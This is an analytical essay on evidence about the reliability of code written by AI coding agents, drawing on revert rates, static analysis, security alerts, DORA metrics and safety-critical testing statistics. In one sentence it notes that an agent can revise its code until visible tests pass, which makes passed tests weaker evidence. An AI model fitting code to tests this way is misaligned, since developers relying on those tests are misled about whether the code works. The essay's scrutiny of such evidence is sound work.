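Open-source projects have public histories, so researchers can compare far more of them, but they have to work out which changes came from AI. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces such as agents' accounts, signatures in the messages attached to commits (saved changes), and configuration files. It then compared how often the same projects reverted agents' and people's commits. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed pull requests from five agents for 90 days after merging.

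| Study | Agent | Agent's changes reverted | Human changes reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| | Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| | OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Kraishan | OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| | Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| | Cursor | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| | GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| | Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |

In the first study, Claude Code's commits were reverted about a third less often than human ones. Its pull requests did no better than human ones in the second study, where the small difference could easily be chance. Agents differ from each other more than they differ from people as a group, so "AI-written code" may be too broad a category for a team choosing a tool.

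The human rate in the second study is seven times the human rate in the first study's comparison with Claude Code, so the two studies can't be measuring the same thing. Kraishan looked for later commits to a change's main file with messages that suggested a revert. This seems to include reverts of other people's work on that file, which would exaggerate the rate for files that many people edit. The human changes also came from 810 repositories, and at most 42% of the agents' changes in the comparison could have come from those repositories. The first study's comparison within projects is therefore more convincing.

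Even within a project, people may give agents different work from what they do themselves. Suppose that agents and people are equally good, and that projects revert 0.6% of simple changes and 2.6% of difficult ones. If half of the human changes are simple, the human revert rate is 1.6%. If three quarters of the agent's changes are simple, its rate is 1.1%. Khosravani and Mockus found these same rates for human changes and Claude Code's, so a difference in the work assigned could produce their result without any difference in skill.

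It is unclear whether agents got easier work. About 55% of Claude Code's commits mentioned fixing a bug, compared with 42% of human commits in the same projects, but bug fixes can be easy or very hard. The mix of tasks also depends on how people use an agent. Devin, for example, both opens pull requests and commits directly. New features made up 45% of its classified pull requests and 21% of its classified commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

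A company could remove this doubt by randomly assigning each task to a person or an agent. If the true revert rates were 1.6% and 1.1%, it would need about 8,300 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company the size of Google could do that in a few weeks.

Mislabelled commits are a limited concern, because random errors make AI and human code look more alike. In Khosravani and Mockus's October 2025 data, searching for Claude Code's own account found only 28,154 of the 850,157 commits that they could attribute to it by combining methods. A study that relied on the account alone would have counted the rest as human. In hand checks, 75% of the labels based on commit messages were correct in one set of data and 90% in a later one. If a quarter of the commits labelled as Claude Code's were really human, and projects reverted those at the human rate, its true revert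 rate would be about 0.9% instead of the measured 1.1%. Labelling errors could create a false advantage for Claude Code only if they weren't random, for instance if developers removed the agent's signature from its riskier work.

### What a revert leaves out

The number of reverts also depends on how engineers handle mistakes. Suppose a team finds 100 faulty changes a year, reverts 50 and repairs the other 50 with a further change. If agents make repairs so easy that the team reverts only 30, the revert count falls by 40% although the code is no better. This could help explain why reverts stayed flat at the company that doubled its output, and why revert rates were low elsewhere.

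Counting follow-up work would reveal such repairs, but the results conflict. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied code that developers had marked with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". In the first week after a commit, the marked code needed about as much further work as human code. After 30 and 90 days it had needed more, and developers were slightly more likely to have fixed it. The extra work was concentrated in a minority of commits.

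Kraishan found no such burden for any of the five agents. Their pull requests needed no more follow-up commits per changed line than human ones, and Claude Code's needed far fewer. But Claude Code's pull requests were also about ten times as long as the human ones, so dividing by length would make almost any count look small. The studies also cover different kinds of AI use, since most of Mao's marked code came from general chatbots and Kraishan's came from agents.

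Neither study followed changes for longer than 90 days. The July fix behind Microsoft's November outage would have counted as a success in both.

### Warnings that stay in the code

Static analysis can find mistakes that nobody has noticed. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran analysis tools on the code before and after each of 302,579 AI-written commits in 6,299 popular projects. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared on a line the commit had changed, then checked whether it was still in the project's latest version.

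About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, for a total of 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Correctness issues made up 6.0% and security issues 4.7%. The most common smell was code that catches every kind of error, sometimes without reporting it. This can do harm because monitoring software shows a program as working normally when its errors go unreported.

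Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still present. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Steady removal should have left a much smaller share of the older issues. It seems more likely that developers fix most issues fairly soon and leave the rest alone, although the older commits also came from different projects and models.

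Liu and colleagues had no human code for comparison, so the 22.7% figure doesn't show that AI-written code is worse. They thought a reliable human group would be too hard to identify, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Earlier research they cite found that code smells introduced by people also remain for a long time. The AI commits removed slightly more smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added more correctness and security issues than they fixed.

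A warning is also much weaker evidence than a failure. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the reported issues were real, but a real issue can be as minor as an unused variable. Of the 28,931 correctness issues, 82% were names that the code used without defining. An undefined name can crash a program, and one such mistake by GitHub Copilot stayed in an Intel project for three weeks. But a single test that runs the line will usually expose it, so these issues are weak evidence about the subtler mistakes that tests miss. All the correctness issues came from about 0.5% of the commits, which averaged 17 or 18 each, so a few bad commits can make up much of the total.

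### Cursor and the cost of more code

The best-known evidence of worse outcomes concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The researchers measured how much each group changed over the same months, so that general trends in open-source software would cancel out. For example, if warnings rose by 40% in the adopting projects and 10% in the others, they would attribute the difference to Cursor.

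Projects that adopted Cursor had 30% more static analysis warnings and 42% more complexity than expected. The complexity score measures how hard code is to follow, and it rises with more branches and deeper nesting. The projects also added several times as much code as usual in the first month, but that gain disappeared after two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity remained. The effects on quality were larger in projects where Cursor users wrote most of the code, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them.

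Most of the rise in warnings and complexity came from having more code. Once He and colleagues' Cursor study adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and the increase in complexity shrank to 9%. The totals still matter to whoever maintains the software, though, as Tornhill argued.

The remaining 9% may not mean that AI generally writes more complicated code. At Google, the median function was equally complex whether a person or an AI wrote it, and Mao and colleagues found only small structural differences between AI-marked code and similar human code.

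The researchers suggest that added complexity later slowed the projects down. But they estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain in speed, and it rose by far less. Developers probably also used Cursor less once the novelty wore off, as the researchers acknowledge. Half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, so many may have had nobody to review the extra code.

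Later work on agents that open their own pull requests has found similar effects. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39% in projects that adopted them. The decline in quality seems to depend partly on how a team works. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that quality fell less in projects with more structured practices for using AI, although complexity still rose by 26.7%. Teams that write careful instructions for their agents are probably careful in other ways too, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference.

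### Security defects

The strongest comparison of security in real projects is again by Mao and colleagues. They matched each piece of AI-marked code with human code of similar length, in the same language and from the same project. The human code was written before the project's first marked use of AI. They ran CodeQL, a tool that searches for security weaknesses and other mistakes, on both. It raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-marked code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code.

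About half of the alerts concerned unused or ineffective code, which is rarely a security problem. Without those alerts, the rates would be roughly 5.6 and 6.6, so most of AI's apparent advantage disappears. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.51 and 0.52 per thousand lines. Developers who admit in a comment that AI wrote their code may also be more careful than those who don't.

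The results differ between languages, and the studies conflict. Mao and colleagues found more high-risk alerts in code marked as AI-written than in human code in C, but fewer in Python and Java. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, found the opposite for each language. They took 787,562 human functions from open-source projects and had AI models write new versions from the descriptions in the code.

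The two studies used different analysis tools and mostly different models. But their results may conflict mainly because Improta and colleagues tested code straight from the model, while Mao and colleagues studied code that developers had chosen to keep and could edit first. Mao and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant to what ends up in real software, though Improta and colleagues' may be a better guide for someone planning to merge agents' code without reading it.

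Findings are more consistent on passwords and access keys written directly into code. Mao and colleagues found fewer of them in AI-marked code, and Kraishan found possible cases in 0.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 2.2% of human ones. Claude Code was an exception at 3.3%, though its pull requests were much longer and so had more room for such mistakes.

Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. Static analysis reported security problems in about a third of its answers. They chose these tasks because earlier code for them had so many problems, so the result does not estimate how often the model writes insecure code in ordinary work.

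All of these figures count patterns that a tool flagged as suspicious, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. Averages are also a poor measure of security, because an attacker may need only one serious weakness. A better study would start from confirmed vulnerabilities and determine whether a person or an AI wrote each faulty line.

### Surveys of outages

Companies that sell testing, monitoring and security tools often publish surveys in which managers say that AI-written code has caused outages. These surveys are weak evidence, partly because the sellers have an interest in alarming results and partly because the managers may not know whether AI wrote the faulty line or whether that line was the main cause. The dispute over Amazon's outages shows how hard this can be to settle even with internal records.

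The usual survey question, whether a company has had an outage caused by AI-written code, is also badly chosen. Suppose a company has ten outages a year from faulty code, AI writes half of its code, and AI-written code is exactly as reliable as human code. The chance that at least one outage comes from AI-written code is 99.9% (1 − 0.5^10). Nearly every company could therefore report an AI-caused outage even if AI had made no difference to the total. A useful survey would need the number of outages per change for AI-written and human-written changes separately, which few managers could supply from memory.

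### How old is this evidence?

Kraishan's pull requests date from July 2025 or earlier, and the Cursor data end in August 2025. Mao's marked code runs to the end of 2025, Liu's commits to March 2026, and Google's to April. Agents today use considerably better models, judging by how quickly AI reviewers improved in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

Current agents probably make fewer mistakes on the same tasks than the agents in these studies did. But as agents improve, people give them harder work and read less of their code. The revert rate could therefore stay steady even if agents had improved a lot, and it could rise without agents having become worse programmers.

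## What error rate would be low enough?

If the revert rate stays the same while the number of changes triples, the number of reverts also triples. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the standard is the rate or the total.

Counting defects per thousand lines rewards an agent for padding its code. The percentage of changes that fail depends on how many easy changes are included. A bank with 50 failures in 1,000 changes could halve its rate by adding 1,000 trivial corrections to its help pages, but its customers would still suffer the same 50 failures. Failures per hour of use are closer to what a user experiences, but they ignore the number of users. Total harm matters most but is the hardest to measure, because someone has to judge how different harms compare, such as wrongly charged late fees and a day without email.

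*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compared three products over their whole working lives. The table uses the paper's figures and an assumed failure rate of one in ten million uses for each product.

| Product | Uses over its lifetime | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system in one nuclear plant | 60 | 0.000006 | 0.0006% |
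| Flight-critical system in 400 airliners | 3.6 million | 0.36 | 30% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | 300 | almost certain |

A rate that is far better than the reactor needs would cause about 300 failures in the cars.

### Three standards

People who ask whether AI-written code is reliable enough usually have one of three standards in mind. The code should fail no more often than code written by the people AI replaces, it should cause no more total harm than before, or its failure rate should stay below a fixed limit that depends on what the software is for.

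Suppose a team ships 1,000 changes a month and 5% of them, or 50, fail. With agents it ships 3,100 a month, the same growth as in pull requests at He's company. For the third standard, suppose the team's customers will tolerate ten failures a month.

| Standard | Failure rate allowed | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the people replaced | 5% | 155 |
| No more harm than before | 1.6% | 50 |
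| Fixed limit | 0.3% | 10 |

The calculation for the second standard is:

new failure rate = old failure rate × (old number of changes ÷ new number of changes)

This assumes that the average failure does as much harm as before. If a better staged rollout halved the harm from each failure, the team could allow twice the rate, or about 3.2%.

Output at some companies has grown much faster. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026). With that much growth, a company that started with a 5% failure rate would have to cut it to about 0.4% to keep the number of failures constant. Spotify's monthly changes more than doubled, and the company responded by reviewing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according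 to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

Matching the defect rate of human programmers is a fair test of an agent as a programmer, but it does little to protect users, who are affected by the total number of defects. Someone also has to choose which programmers to compare the agent with, and their defect rates vary enormously.

Holding total harm constant protects users better but can be too strict. If a bank doubled its number of human programmers and their failures doubled too, hardly anyone would say the programmers had become careless, and the bank would point out that it now does twice as much for its customers.

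### More software also does more good

That reply is often right. Suppose each change that works gives users 1 unit of benefit and each failure does 10 units of harm. If 5% of changes fail, 1,000 changes produce 950 units of benefit and 500 of harm, a net gain of 450. At the same failure rate, 3,100 changes produce a net gain of 1,395 (2,945 − 1,550). On these numbers, additional changes are worthwhile as long as fewer than one in eleven fails.

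The weak point is the assumption that the extra changes are worth as much as the original ones. A sensible team does its most valuable work first. If each of the extra 2,100 changes is worth only a third of a unit, they produce 665 units of benefit and 1,050 of harm, so users would be better off without them. Jennifer Riggins, the technology journalist whom Coelho interviewed, had a similar doubt about Anthropic's figures. She wondered what all the changes were for, and suspected that users would accept only so many because people dislike change.

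The benefits and the harm may also go to different people. The bank earns money from a new feature, but a customer who never uses it may pay a wrong fee because of it, and a net gain doesn't help that customer much.

For ordinary software, it therefore seems reasonable to let total failures rise somewhat if the team can say what users get in return. Keeping the total constant is still a good default, because the team then has to justify any increase.

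### How often do changes fail now?

The usual measure is the change failure rate, which Google's research programme DORA made popular. RedMonk (2025) defines it as the share of deployments (installations of new code on the live system) that fail. A deployment counts as failed if it needs immediate repair.

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?* reports that only 8.5% of teams had a change failure rate of 2% or less. Another 26% had rates between 8% and 16%, and 39.5% had rates above 16%. The 5% rate in the example would therefore be lower than that of at least 65% of teams. These are the latest figures because DORA decided not to run a survey in 2026 (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*).

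Other sources give much lower rates. The *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* from DX, which sells measurement tools, uses an industry benchmark of 4% and says that many organisations' rates now swing three percentage points either way.

The size of deployments could explain much of the gap. If 5% of changes are faulty and a team deploys each one separately, 5% of its deployments fail. If it deploys ten at a time, about 40% fail (1 − 0.95^10), even though the share of faulty changes is the same. Survey respondents may also remember failures differently from how software records them.

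RedMonk reports that the change failure rate didn't fit well statistically with DORA's other measures, so in 2024 DORA added a rework rate, the share of deployments a team hadn't planned but had to make because of a problem in the live system. In 2025 DORA also stopped sorting teams into performance tiers, so it no longer officially defines a good rate.

There is some evidence that AI makes the rate worse. Google's Harvey and DeBellis warned in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (2025) that making more changes leads to instability where controls are weak. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), DORA's calculator for estimating the returns from AI assumes that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. For the team in the example, that would mean 186 failures a month. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) says readers will need to adapt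 the calculator's assumptions to their own circumstances.

The same article cites DORA for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, but Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* lists this as a finding by Faros, another company that sells measurement tools. Incidents and reverts are different, but a rise that large is hard to reconcile with the steady revert rates at He's company and at Google. Planning around the figure would be unwise until someone outside Faros has found something similar.

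### Error budgets

Engineers who run large online services often set a limit on harm instead of on the number of failed changes. In site reliability engineering, which Google developed for running live systems, a team agrees on a target such as having the service work 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which comes to 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month.

While some of the error budget remains, the team can release changes as fast as it likes. Once failures use it up, the team stops adding features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target. The target is set below 100% because each further improvement costs more and would hardly be noticeable to users whose own phones and internet connections fail more often than the service does.

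Suppose each failed change breaks the bank's payment service for ten minutes. If the failures affect every customer, four of them use nearly the whole budget. If a staged rollout limits each failure to 1% of customers, each uses a tenth of a minute, and 155 failures use 15.5 minutes. The team could triple its output at the same failure rate and still meet its target. But the rollout has to limit almost every failure this way, because a single one that reached all customers for an hour would exceed the month's budget.

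Microsoft's November outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. For a user who was cut off throughout, that would use up about 33 months of the downtime allowed by a 99.9% availability target.

An error budget covers only what the team measures, so wrong late fees would not count against it unless the bank tracked them. The idea also doesn't suit software that can kill people, because few people would accept a few deaths a month in exchange for faster releases.

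### Limits for software that can kill

For such software, industry bodies and regulators set fixed limits. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, divides safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats, into four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a function that runs only when something goes wrong may fail at most one time in ten. Each higher level divides that limit by ten, so at level 4 it is one in 10,000. For functions that run continuously, the limits go from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 to one in 100 million hours at level 4.

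Commercial aviation has the best-known limit. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. If an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, each one's share is:

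1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

So even this fixed limit began as a comparison with the past, meant to ensure that new systems did not make flying more dangerous.

These schemes are awkward to apply to software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that IEC 61508 sets a required failure rate for a safety function but doesn't require anyone to show that its software achieves it. The standard recommends methods for developing the software instead. Ladkin and Littlewood think engineers should routinely demonstrate the rate, but know of very few cases in which anyone has.

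### What a clean record can show

One reason is that low failure rates are very hard to demonstrate. The earlier calculation for 3,000 random test inputs works for any number *n* of independent trials. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that they all succeed at a failure rate of *p*, equal to 5% gives approximately:

95% upper limit on the failure rate = 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 changes without a failure, a team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its changes fail. To claim with the same confidence that its failure rate is below the 1.6% that kept total harm constant, it would need about 186 changes in a row without a failure.

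A team whose failure rate is only just low enough will rarely make 300 changes without a failure. If exactly 1% of its changes fail, the chance is about 5%, and even at 0.1% it is only 74%. A team can also show that its rate is low enough with a few failures in the record, but it then needs more changes.

Applied to the safety integrity levels, the rule gives the following requirements, which match those that Ladkin and Littlewood list.

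| Level | Highest failure rate when needed | Clean trials required | Highest failure rate in continuous use | Failure-free hours required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in a million hours | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million |

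Even the lowest level for continuous use requires about 34 years of operation without a failure, though several copies can accumulate those hours between them. Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would require three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each carrying passengers for 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to accumulate them.

The rule also requires that someone notice every failure, that the failure rate stay constant, and that future use match past use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the match be exact. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The software might have run perfectly for years without that combination ever occurring. If the combination occurs now and then in a new installation, the software will fail there, even if it is otherwise used in the same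 way.

In another of their examples, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

For coding agents, the condition about future use is the easiest to break. Three hundred changes to help pages with no known defects are very weak evidence about the next change to the rules for late fees. Some of the 300 may also contain defects that nobody has run into yet. The July fix behind Microsoft's outage contained a defect that nobody ran into for more than three months.

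### A million years of testing

In 1993, two papers argued that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate the failure rates that aviation demands. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours between failures on average, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

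One shortcut they considered is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program had reduced its failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

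Running several versions of a program and taking a vote doesn't help either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, engineers would probably not see it in a century of testing. They would conclude that the failures were independent and overestimate the system's reliability about a thousandfold.

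Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months instead of a million years. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which describe how evidence should change a person's beliefs. Suppose someone knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing. Under a standard assumption about their initial ignorance, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is:

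*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To be 99% sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, it must first run for 99,000 hours without failing. Greater confidence requires good reasons to trust the program before testing it, and Littlewood and Strigini did not think the available evidence about how a team had developed its software could provide anything close to the confidence aviation needs.

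Computing is far cheaper now than in 1993, which weakens part of this argument. If running one copy of a program in a simulator costs five cents an hour, three billion hours cost $150 million, and a simulator that runs faster than real time would cost less. An aircraft manufacturer could afford that. But the result would be reliable only if the simulator produced rare situations about as often as the real world does, including ones its designers never thought of. Microsoft's load tests failed to reveal the July defect partly because their mix of traffic was wrong, even though Microsoft could observe its real traffic every day.

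### What safety engineers rely on instead

Software can be less reliable if the system around it has other safeguards. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a nuclear reactor whose main protection software was allowed to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. That was acceptable because the reactor had other defences, above all a simpler backup system that used no software. If the backup also fails once in 1,000 times, and the two fail independently, both will fail together once in a million times. Independence is an assumption here too, but it is more plausible for two such different systems than for two programs written from the same specification.

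Engineers can also test a requirement of one failure in 1,000. The operator planned to run 5,000 simulated emergencies, and about 4,600 without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the software meets the requirement. It offered this test as an extra, because the official approval of the reactor's software was based on other arguments.

Most safety approvals rest on arguments of that kind. Engineers show that they followed strict development methods, inspected the code, tested it systematically and perhaps proved parts of it correct. Bertolino and Strigini think that people who do this work are usually trying to make it likely that the software has no dangerous defects at all, which is different from showing that it has a low failure rate. They express the relation between the two as follows:

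chance of no failures in *T* uses = *P* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *f*)^*T*

Here *P* is the chance that the software has no dangerous defects, and *f* is its failure rate if it has any. If *f* is one in a million flights and the software certainly has a dangerous defect, the 400 airliners have less than a 3% chance of completing their 3.6 million flights without a failure. If there is instead a 90% chance that the software has no such defect, the fleet's chance rises to just over 90%, because software without dangerous defects stays safe however long people use it.

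The 90% is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini consider it plausible for very simple programs that engineers have checked exhaustively, or for programs where someone has proved that one particular kind of failure can't happen. They would want statistics on how often the same methods had produced defect-free programs before, but nobody was collecting that data. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, so more programs could qualify than in 1998, but only if the specification covers every dangerous failure.

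They also warn against skipping realistic tests. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the rocket, and a single realistic test would have revealed it.

Nobody has measured the failure rate of airliner software down to one in a billion hours, yet airliners have an excellent safety record. This is a good argument against demanding three billion failure-free hours from AI-written code, since nobody has produced such evidence for human code. It is a weaker argument for trusting the agent that wrote the code, because decades of service support the belief that the industry's methods work when experienced engineers apply them. If agents do the same work, the paperwork may look identical while some of what made the methods effective is missing.

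### Does the evidence carry over to the next model?

AI companies replace their models every few months. Code that an agent has already written doesn't change when that happens, so the code's record in use still counts. But the agent's record as a programmer was set using the old model.

Littlewood and Wright studied how long the next test should be after the reactor software fails one and engineers fix the fault. The regulator proposed treating the repaired program as new and repeating the same test. Littlewood and Wright showed that this can be too lenient, because an early failure is a sign of poor work in general. The table gives their results for the same requirement as before, one failure in 1,000 with 99% confidence.

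| First test failed on trial | Clean trials then required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

They preferred a stricter version, which requires a high chance of handling a given number of future emergencies without a failure. Under that rule, the next test is always longer than the one the program failed.

Both versions assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright admitted that this isn't cautious enough, since there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and they had no model for that. Replacing an AI model changes much more than repairing one fault does, so the old model's record should count for even less.

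An earlier model's record is still some evidence about its replacement, because the new model usually comes from the same company and works with the same tools and checks. The new model is probably better on average, but it could still make new kinds of rare mistakes, which matter most to a team that needs a very low failure rate.

Teams that ship more changes can collect fresh evidence faster. A team that ships 3,100 changes a month can make 300 in about three days, and a whole month without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is under 0.1%. The team would need 30,000 clean changes to support a claim of under one in 10,000. That would take nearly ten months, and the company would probably have replaced the model again by then.

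Small differences between models also take a long time to detect. A team would need to compare about 8,100 changes from each model, or more than five months of work, to have an 80% chance of noticing that the new model's changes fail 6% of the time instead of 5%. A jump from 5% to 10% would usually be obvious within 300 changes from the new model. A sensible team would therefore introduce a new model the way it introduces new code, starting with a small share of the low-risk work. It would keep the old model on its most critical code while that model is still available.

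## What supports human reliability besides the checks, and do AI agents have it?

When a team replaces its AI model, it loses part of the track record it has built up, and this matters more if tests partly measure the programmer. Hoare thought the real value of tests was that they expose weak methods, poor concentration and lack of skill in the people who write the code. Programmers who kept failing their tests were soon given easier work. He thought the most reliable code came from teams that had survived ten years or more of testing and deadlines.

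Suppose a careful programmer's changes fail their tests 5% of the time and a careless programmer's fail 30% of the time. The careful one has about a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row, and the careless one has less than a 0.1% chance. So 20 passes in a row are strong evidence that a new colleague is careful, and a careful person has probably also handled the cases that nobody tested.

That last step is a problem for premise 4, which says the checks work regardless of who wrote the code. People also use passed tests as a reason to trust code the tests never ran, and how good a reason that is depends on the author. It is a weaker reason when the author is an agent that can revise its code until the visible tests pass.

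An agent's closest equivalent to a developer's ten-year record is a set of measurements of one model version doing one kind of work with particular tools and instructions. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* points out that the same prompt can produce different code each time, and that model updates also change the behaviour.

Hoare also wanted every failed test to lead to a repair of the process that produced the fault. A programmer whose mistake charged customers wrong late fees will probably check date limits more carefully afterwards. An agent may start its next task with no memory of the mistake, unless the team adds a test or writes the lesson into its instructions. A written lesson can reach every agent at once, which is an advantage over people, but a weakness in the model also affects every agent that uses it. If the model tends to handle time zones wrongly, all the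 code it writes is suspect, whereas one programmer with the same weakness on a team of ten would make only about a tenth of the team's code suspect.

### Are agents' mistakes harder to predict?

Gavran compares coding agents to self-driving cars. A person who passes an hour-long driving test may drive anywhere, because examiners can judge a human driver's general skill from a short sample. A self-driving car could pass the same test and still fail in a rare situation that wasn't in its training data. Likewise, a few tests are often enough for human code because other programmers know what mistakes people tend to make. Gavran expects agents to make "much weirder and less predictable mistakes", so he wants far more tests of their code, preferably generated from a formal model.

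He gave no data on agents' mistakes, but there is now some evidence that they differ from people's. Improta and colleagues sorted static analysis findings by type and found that over 56% of those in human-written Python concerned interfaces, meaning how pieces of code fit together. AI-written Python had a different mix, including structural problems that were uncommon in the human code. However, many static analysis findings concern style and would never cause a failure.

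*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) attributes a substantial share of the most commonly reported bugs to hallucination, in which a model makes something up. For example, an agent might call a library function that doesn't exist. People seldom make this mistake, but it's usually easy to catch because it shows up the first time the line runs.

The mistakes AI agents make may not be hard to predict. Trail of Bits asked models from three companies to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a number. All three produced the same code, which behaved subtly differently from the original for very large numbers. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searching for bugs reported more local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, than human maintainers had fixed, but the agents' findings resembled one another. That study is about finding bugs, so it is only indirect evidence about writing them. Shared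 failures make voting less useful, but they also help testers, who can check one model's code for mistakes they have seen in another's.

The best reply to Gavran is that a team can measure an agent in ways it could never measure a person. The bank could have an agent write the late-fee rule 1,000 times from the same starting point. If the agent gets day three wrong once in 200 attempts on average, there is a 99.3% chance that the mistake will appear at least once (1 − 0.995^1000). A person couldn't start fresh each time, because they would remember the earlier attempts. Programmers took decades to learn how people err, but a team could learn a fair amount about a new model in days.

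Such a profile goes out of date. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them and did not find that agents' pull requests carried a higher risk of defects. The share that introduced bugs fell over successive quarters, although only one of the drops was statistically significant. The decline may be due to better models or to reviewers who had learned what to look for.

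A thousand attempts at the late-fee rule also give little evidence about a task that nobody thought to test, and Gavran's objection remains strongest for such tasks. It is a good reason not to rely on a few tests when an agent does unfamiliar work, but a weaker reason to distrust an agent on work where the team has measured it many times.

### When nobody has read the code

A defect that escapes the checks is easier to find and repair for people who know the code. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much people understand of code that AI helped them write. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, followed by a quiz. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked 35 students, academics and developers to find errors planted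 in code they had just produced. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested what 55 students remembered of their programming tasks two days later.

| Experiment | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Oertel and colleagues | Planted errors found | 80% | 88.5% |
| Bergh and Vassar | Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

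In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill most needed for repair. The engineers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. The result runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which published a summary of the trial and sells coding agents.

The loss was small in Oertel's experiment compared with the time saved. Participants finished a programming task in about 15 minutes with AI and 25 without, then spent only half a minute longer searching the AI-assisted code for errors. But each task needed only a single function, and several participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the program. Ten admitted to checking the AI's code only superficially, and one described being done as soon as the tests passed.

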